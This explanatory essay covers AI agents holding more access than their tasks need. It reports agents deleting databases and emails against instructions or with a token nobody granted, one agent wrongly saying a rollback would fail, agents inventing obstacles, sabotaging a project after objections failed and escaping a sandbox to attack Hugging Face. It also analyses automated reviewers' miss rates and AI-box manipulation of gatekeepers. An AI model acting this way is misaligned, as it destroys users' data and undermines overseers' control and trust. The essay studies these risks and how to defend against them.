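AI agents with broad access have deleted databases and emails that their users wanted to keep. In three widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, the agent had or could get access that its task did not require, and narrower permissions would have prevented the loss.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a platform that lets people create software by describing what they want. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reprints a press account, Lemkin had spent nine days directing the agent to build a front end, the part of an app that people see, for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted the database.

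The agent needed some data to display while building a front end, but a copy would have been enough, and it had no need to change anything during the freeze. It could still delete the real records because the freeze was only an instruction and Replit had not separated the development database, where programmers try things out, from the production database, which holds an app's live data. Within days, Replit began separating the two automatically, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. The company also added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without touching live code. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025).

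Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026. OpenClaw had performed well on a test inbox for weeks, so she connected it to her real one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it deleted more than 200 messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The extent of the loss is uncertain, because the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes the case as an attempt to delete emails.

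An agent only needs to read mail to suggest deletions. On Gmail, the read-only scope would have been enough, and the server would have blocked every deletion even if the agent ignored its instructions. Yue would then have had to delete the messages herself or widen the agent's access after approving its list. With Gmail's modify scope, the agent could have moved messages to the trash but not immediately erased them, so she could have recovered them.

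PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the live system. It found an access token on disk, which works like a password, and used it to delete a storage volume hosted by Railway. The volume held the live data and the backups. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

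The agent needed access only to staging. According to Crane, the token was meant for managing web domains, but it could also be used to delete production data. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have rejected the command. A sandbox that kept the agent from accessing the token would also have prevented the loss.

Nobody gave the agent this token for the task, so the agent took access its user had not granted. But the token had far more power than it needed and was stored where the agent could read it. Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A more careful model would have stopped to ask, but a token with narrower permissions would have protected the data even if the model did not.

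Railway's own design made the mistake harder to undo. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while deletions ordered by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the database and then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions ordered by programs.

Lemkin's and Yue's agents both did things their users had told them not to do. Crane says Cursor's agent also broke its safety rules, and listed them when he asked for an explanation. A model's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but the case still illustrates that written rules may not stop an agent whose login lets it break them.

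### OWASP's ranking and the incident record

Three famous accidents are too few to show how common such losses are. OWASP (2026) used a much larger record for the new edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications, published in August 2026. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. For the new one, according to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk. The incidents counted for a quarter of each risk's final score, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest.

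The project's leaders gave the practitioners' vote more weight because one unusual year of incidents could otherwise distort the list. Public incident records also miss risks that companies work hard to prevent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first because of practitioners' votes and would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

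Expert judgment and the incident record seem to agree on excessive agency. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, technology chief of the agent-security company Zenity, says they agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. His company sells protection against it, so he has an interest in drawing attention to it.

The ranking is better evidence that security specialists consider excessive agency urgent than of how much it has harmed users. Its rise from sixth to third doesn't measure an increase in harm, because the ranking method changed between the two editions and a risk can rise when others fall. A vulnerability database is also limited as evidence of harm, since it lists flaws that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

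Some failures never enter public records because a company notices them internally. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In a later case, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing system and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. An automated check blocked the commands.

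### Narrow permissions and isolated environments

OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, fewer functions and narrower permissions. These limits work whether an agent misunderstands an instruction, invents a fact or obeys an attacker, so a company doesn't need to predict which will happen. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth, quoted by ReversingLabs, adds that a login should expire quickly and be easy to revoke. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent came across it.

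These safeguards take effort to set up. Someone has to work out what the agent needs before it starts, then revise its permissions when the task changes. According to Anthropic, any task that needs the network or the user's own computer also breaks isolation. For example, an agent that repairs a live website cannot do all its work on a copy.

Vendors can build some of these safeguards in for their customers. Replit's separation of databases and Railway's delay protect people who never think about permissions. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar advice from Steve Wilson, who co-leads the OWASP project and also works for a security company. He recommends read-only tools, access under the user's own limited identity, and a fixed set of rules between the model and other systems. People would then need to approve only actions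 that are hard to reverse.

OWASP also recommends logging what agents do and limiting how fast they can act. These measures reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. If Yue's agent had been limited to deleting ten messages an hour, it would have needed 20 hours to delete 200, and she would have had time to get to her computer and stop it.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that restrictions can make a system less secure. According to ReversingLabs, he argues that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair security gaps, and that nobody can approve its behavior in advance because it acts differently each time. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This is a good reason to give a repair agent the access that repairs require, but a weaker reason to let a web design agent delete a production database, because adapting after the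 deletion doesn't restore the data.

### Rules that users write in advance

A user could avoid both constant prompts and technical configuration by writing a few general rules, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested this in August 2026 with the simulated assistant described earlier, which took 18 actions in one day, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for.

People in one group decided on every action. In the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and sending ten to the user. People in the third group wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

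| Method | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each step, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. Yan added some participants to the rules group late in the study instead of assigning everyone at random. Among the 94 participants originally assigned at random, the gap was 25 points.

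The likely reason is that people chose "ask" about four times out of five, so they still had to decide during the task, and they then usually approved. Rules that said "allow" let through only 15 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group. Even if participants had blocked all 15, they would have stopped only 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the step-by-step group.

People with rules may have approved more at the prompts because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Part of the difference in approval rates arose because cautious people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it. This can't explain the lower share of actions blocked overall, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

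Both actions that involved private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without preventing anything the user wanted. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't know what the assistant would need later. The four categories were also broad, so someone who said "never" to all spending couldn't have the assistant book an airport ride.

Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same colleague, the assistant could offer to send future ones without asking, while still asking about new recipients. Such rules would require less work from the user, but each one would permanently give the assistant a little more access, so it matters whether the user reads the offer.

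Participants felt equally in control under all three methods, so someone who relies on that feeling may not notice that their rules give them little protection.

### A second model as the gatekeeper

Automated review takes less of the user's attention during the task, because another model decides whether the agent may act. In Claude Code's auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading a file go ahead. For riskier actions, the reviewing model first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews the same information again more carefully. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

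The second look makes the system much less annoying to use, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the two steps on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and adding the second look reduced that to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

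The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March 2026 is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any actions that nobody noticed. Misses can add up during long tasks. If an agent attempted ten actions like those in the 52 cases and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is about 84%.

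Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who had turned off every check, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand.

In auto mode, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions so that the agent can't persuade that model. This removes most of the agent's opportunity to do so, and it addresses a worry much like the one behind the AI-box experiment, whose rules required the gatekeeper to keep listening.

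An experiment also gives some support for hiding the agent's messages and the results of its actions from the reviewer. When Anthropic included them, the reviewer did worse on the 52 cases. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and let the agent's own framing influence the decision more, so the test can't separate the effects of distraction and persuasion. A reviewer that saw only the actions, without the user's messages, missed even fewer dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

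A human gatekeeper can't work for long without hearing why an agent needs something, because unusual requests are hard to judge without the reasons. Auto mode has the same difficulty, so it relies on what the user has said. Auto mode protects the reviewing model from persuasion but doesn't protect the user, who still reads everything the agent writes.

The reviewer model in Yan's experiment referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people then approved them 46% of the time. Claude Code's reviewer avoids this problem by normally blocking the action instead of asking the user, though it sometimes stops an action the user would have wanted.

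### How much protection automated review gives

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. It also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

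Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The share was lower in auto mode at every severity level the company tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

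Tests with deliberate attacks avoid some of these problems because every system faces the same attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests the company did more than fix the cases Apollo showed it.

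Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models provided nearly all of the protection in this test. Codex's Auto-review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 5.83% of attacks succeeding, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which might do better.

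### Automated review as the default

Anthropic justified making auto mode the default in 2026 by arguing that tired people provide poor protection. In its study of 1,053 testers, the automated check caught far more planted commands than the people did. Many users had also turned off approval prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Automated review gives people who skip approvals a check they might not otherwise have.

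The change also takes more decisions away from users, including people who never chose to give them up. The company that sells the agent now also supplies the gatekeeper and writes its more than twenty default rules. Users and employers can adjust these rules, but few people are likely to check how a model applies rules they didn't write. According to Yan, Michael and Roesner found that current systems often make people choose between repeated approval requests and automated review that is hard to inspect.

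How much users lose when an automated check approves commands for them depends on how carefully they reviewed those commands before. Someone who approved every command without reading it had already given up the decision. A careful reviewer loses more, including regular practice at judging what an agent does, and may find it harder to step in when the check fails. Anthropic expects agents in auto mode to work unattended for longer, so people will also have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

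A company could let automated review handle routine commands and have people decide on the most serious ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Under the new default, they have to switch modes or have an administrator turn auto mode off to do so.

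## Does freely given access refute the early prediction?

Freely given access refutes the early prediction if the prediction was that AI systems would, in practice, get their power by manipulating people. Most agents got their access from people who wanted work done, and there is no well-documented case of a deployed agent talking a reluctant person into widening its permissions. But the 2002 argument was about a confined AI and a gatekeeper who meant to keep it confined, and few agents today are confined or have such a gatekeeper.

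There are at least four ways to interpret the record:

- The prediction named the wrong cause. AI systems got wide access because people found it useful to give it to them.
- The prediction applied only to a confined AI, so it remains untested.
- Manipulation is unnecessary while access is free, but it could appear when people refuse.
- AI systems already influence people into giving them access, but so gradually that nobody sees it as manipulation.

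Some of these answers can be true together. For example, the early writers could have been wrong about why agents would get access but right about what a boxed AI would do.

### The early scenario and present conditions

| Element | Early scenario | Present conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The AI can only exchange text with its keepers | Most agents start with tools, though sandboxes and some laboratory tests confine them |
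| Wary gatekeeper | A person determined to refuse | Users who approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, or an automated check that does not see the agent's arguments |
| Motivated AI | It has a goal that escape would serve | Some agents exceed their limits to finish a task or pass a test, with little sign of a lasting aim to gain power |
| Superior persuasion | Far beyond any human | Better than professionals in short text conversations, but untested against a determined gatekeeper with real access to protect |
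| One decisive release | A single decision frees the AI, perhaps irreversibly | Many separate grants, which people can often withdraw but seldom add up |

Of the parts of the early scenario, persuasive skill has come closest to what was predicted, and the person deciding whether to grant access has changed most. An AI doesn't need much skill to influence someone who already wants to say yes, so its success with that person is little evidence of how it would do with someone who wants to say no.

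Because people give an agent access one piece at a time rather than in a single release, mistakes are easier to correct. A user who regrets connecting an agent to a mailbox can disconnect it. But giving access this way also means that nobody has to decide whether the agent should have all the access it ends up with.

### Did the early writers name the wrong cause?

Individual accounts support the view that people hand over access for their own reasons. Hansson (2026), in *Clankers with claws*, describes setting up OpenClaw on a virtual machine, isolated from personal data and logins, while other people were giving it everything on their own computers "despite the repeated warnings" about the risk. Willison quotes a post in which an agent said "my human gave me hands". According to the post, the agent's owner had installed software that let it control an Android phone over the internet, including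 opening any app, tapping and typing. An agent's post is weak evidence of its owner's reasons, but these accounts fit what Ma and colleagues found among OpenClaw's users.

Yudkowsky now agrees that companies didn't need persuading. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, he and Soares call the idea that AI companies might try to box advanced AI "rather quaint". They point out that companies train models on computers connected to the internet, let them run arbitrary code and build them into products with access to people's email, photos and calendars. Much like Gwern, they argue that companies do this because an AI with more access earns more money, and a company that limited access would lose to a more reckless one.

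Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people often misunderstand their old argument. They say their main point was that an AI must affect the world to be useful, and that any channel it uses to do so can also cause harm, though they do think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. If that was the main point, today's agents don't refute it, because people are giving them access in order to use them.

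This account is only partly convincing. Yudkowsky's 2002 message was about persuasion, and the rules of the AI-box experiment counted only a change of mind as a win. So people who took persuasion to be the central claim read the most famous part of the argument correctly.

The general point is also a claim about danger, not about how AI systems would get access. It would hold whether users freely gave an agent their passwords or the agent got them by trickery or theft. So it isn't evidence that the early writers foresaw how AI systems have mostly gotten access.

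Their opponents made a worse forecast, because they expected builders to keep a powerful AI tightly confined. The two sides debated for years whether confinement would work, and companies then released products that mostly did without it. Gwern and others who expected convenience and competition to determine how much access AI would get made a better forecast.

### Has anyone tested the prediction about a confined AI?

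Agents that were never confined can neither refute nor support a claim about what a confined AI would do. Someone who defends the prediction by saying it applies only to confined AI therefore can't also cite today's wide access as evidence for it.

Beren (2023), in *Boxing might work but we wont use it*, argued that boxing might work but that people would not use it well, or even attempt it. Beren had been more optimistic about boxing than most people on LessWrong, reasoning that builders could combine many independent safeguards and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to defeat them all if it knew little about them. Beren still held that technical view but gave up on boxing because Microsoft had just connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through its search engine Bing, and free software made it easy for anyone to give a language model tools. Beren expected companies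 to put far more powerful systems online immediately.

That forecast was right about most products but too broad. Companies still confine models for some purposes, as OpenAI does with Codex's sandbox. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes stricter confinement during OpenAI's tests of how well two models could turn security flaws into working attacks. Because the tests were internal, OpenAI locked the models in a sandbox without internet access but ran them without the filters that normally stop them from attacking. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

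The models got out by technical means, which counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view that the human would be the weakest part of the box. At least for models this good at hacking, the software may be weaker. But OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computers, not to persuade a gatekeeper to release them, so the case doesn't show whether a person would have refused.

Some skeptics doubt the conditional prediction itself. The blog post *levels of superpersuasion* argues that great intelligence can't always make up for a narrow communication channel. A chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and an AI limited to a few hundred words might be similarly handicapped. The post also argues that people often persuade each other by offering something in exchange. A car dealer can offer a ride and an employer can offer money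 or status, but an AI in a box can offer little besides words.

These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could get anyone to do anything, the post's most extreme level of persuasion, but weaker reasons to trust a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper may already half want to release the AI, unlike someone asked to kill their grandmother, the post's example of something no argument could achieve. The AI may also have something to offer, such as a cure or a finished product. And models using only text have already beaten professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

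*levels of superpersuasion* is more open to milder possibilities. It suggests that an AI might become as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and adapt its approach to large numbers of people at once. But the AI would need access to those people, which keeping it in a box could prevent.

Other critics accept that a box would eventually fail but blame the early writers for saying so too forcefully. In their view, people concerned about AI risk concluded that boxing was hopeless and stopped asking companies to do it, so OpenAI faced little organized demand to keep its models offline when it began connecting them to the internet. These critics think even an imperfect box would have been worthwhile because it might have provided months or years to study weaker systems.

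Defenders of the early writers reply that most of them doubted only that a box could hold an increasingly capable AI for long, and never agreed that boxing was useless in the meantime. Companies also had strong commercial reasons not to box their models, because internet access made their products more useful, and a campaign by a small community might not have changed that. There is no public evidence that a major AI company planned to box its models and dropped the plan because of Yudkowsky's argument. The critics' case is more plausible for safety researchers, who could have spent more time on containment. If the critics are right, the prediction discouraged people from building the boxes that would have tested it.

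### Would agents manipulate people who refused?

An agent that wants wider access only as a means to an end has no reason to lie to a user who offers it. Agents that are honest with users who freely give access might therefore still manipulate users who refuse. If this interpretation is right, deception and pressure should be more common after refusals, which people can check now.

Anthropic's account of what happens when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action is mostly reassuring. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction from Anthropic to respect the limit in good faith and look for a safer path, not a way around the block. In the three internal incidents that Anthropic published in August, Claude then either found a safer path or checked with the user. But Anthropic chose which incidents to publish, and how an agent behaves just after receiving that instruction is a poor guide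 to how it would behave without it.

Other cases are less reassuring. The agent that attacked Shambaugh did so after he rejected its code, and in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini secretly sabotaged a project after its objections failed.

Deception can also appear when an agent's rules leave it no honest way to comply. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes deployed agents in this position. A company might tell its customer service agent to be helpful and truthful, withhold certain information and never send a customer elsewhere. If the system behind the agent then has a routine failure, no reply can satisfy every rule. Even with no attacker involved, agents sometimes invented an outside obstacle, such as an audit restriction or a timeout, and presented it as fact.

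These agents were making excuses, not seeking power, but a similar lie could widen an agent's access. For example, an agent that can't open a folder might blame an invented fault, and the user might respond by supplying an administrator's password. This kind of manipulation wouldn't require a long-term plan.

**An illustration with invented probabilities.** Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain model would manipulate people if they refused it access. The person first looks at many sessions in which users granted whatever the model needed, and finds no manipulation. A model that would manipulate when refused has a 98% chance of producing such a clean record, because it had almost no reason to manipulate anyone. A model that would not has a 100% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new probability is

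(0.50 × 0.98) / (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 1.00) ≈ 0.4949

The person then looks at sessions in which users really refused, and again finds no manipulation. This time, a model of the manipulative kind has only a 30% chance of a clean record:

(0.4949 × 0.30) / (0.4949 × 0.30 + 0.5051 × 1.00) ≈ 0.23

| Evidence | Chance of it if the model would manipulate when refused | Chance of it if the model would not | Probability afterward |
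|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| No manipulation where users granted access | 98% | 100% | 49% |
| No manipulation after real refusals either | 30% | 100% | 23% |

Evidence changes a probability only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. A model that would manipulate people to get access and a model that wouldn't both behave well when they get the access they need, so good behavior there hardly distinguishes them. Refusing access gives the first model a reason to manipulate. More sessions like the existing ones wouldn't help much, because neither model has that reason when access is granted.

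The second result depends on whether investigators would notice the manipulation. If the manipulative model would act in 70% of such tests but investigators would catch it only half the time, its chance of a clean record rises from 30% to 65%, and the probability falls only to about 39%. If it would wait until it was confident of success, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, its chance of a clean record might be 95%, and the probability would stay at about 48%.

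Skeptics who cite the good behavior of today's AI rely mostly on cases where people granted it access. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's broader theory that advanced AI will develop goals alien to ours and kill everyone. They note that millions of people use AI every day and often give it new tools, "yet we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". They compare suspecting hidden motives without specific evidence to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

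They don't discuss the persuasion argument, and their observation is weaker evidence against it than against the broader theory, because an AI that has just been given a new tool has no gatekeeper to persuade. Their complaint about method is harder to dismiss. If a theory is compatible with an AI behaving honestly after it is granted access, behaving honestly after it is refused access, and manipulating people, then none of these behaviors can count against the theory.

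In *mechanize work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people. A model that knew this would gain nothing by trying, so the absence of attempts proves little. This is a reasonable reply about a takeover, but it applies less well to small gains in access. An agent that couldn't take over could still benefit from a lie that gets it one more password. If agents were strongly inclined to manipulate people for access, we should expect to see minor attempts long before dangerous ones.

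Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that AI will pass through many levels of power between helpless and unstoppable, which will give people time to observe and correct problems. They expect the most plausible risks to resemble known faults, such as flattery and cheating on tests. The attack on Hugging Face fits that expectation, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but it also shows that a known fault can do a lot of damage.

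AISI has since reported that a model tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, so the illustration's assumption that nobody finds any manipulation no longer holds. The report shows that at least one model will sometimes attempt manipulation. It is now more useful to ask how often models do this after a refusal, but we can't calculate a rate from a handful of incidents.

### Is the influence too gradual to see?

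People may also miss an AI that gains influence over months as a trusted adviser if they look only for what the early writers imagined, a conversation that ends in the AI's release. *levels of superpersuasion* says that many people "already seem to run their life by Claude", and calls this role a strong basis for persuasion. It adds that an AI could get people to do what it wanted without being unusually persuasive if it ran a company or a government much better than a human.

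Much of this influence would not be manipulation. Suppose an assistant does accurate work for six months, and its user connects it to a calendar, then a mailbox, then a bank account. The assistant's work influenced each decision by giving the user sound evidence that it is reliable at such tasks. If it had hidden its mistakes to keep the user's trust, it would have gained the same permissions through deception.

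Flattery is the best candidate for gradual manipulation because it can exploit a user's wish for approval without any one message seeming important. Both sides of the dispute over Mechanize's essay accept that models have flattered their users. S.K. attributes GPT-4o's flattery to training that rewarded it, which suggests how an AI could manipulate people without planning to. If a company trains a model on users' reactions, and users react better to flattering answers, the model learns to flatter. Users then come to trust it more than its work deserves, and some may give it more access.

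The last step lacks evidence. The usage figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show whether people who use a more flattering model give it more permissions. Developers who grant broad access to coding agents also have simpler reasons, such as saving time and avoiding permission prompts.

This interpretation becomes impossible to refute if visible manipulation counts as evidence for it and the absence of visible manipulation only shows that the influence is gradual. It is testable if it predicts a difference, for example that people will give more access to a flattering model than to a blunt one that does equally good work. If people gave both models the same access, flattery would be a poor explanation for the permissions agents hold.
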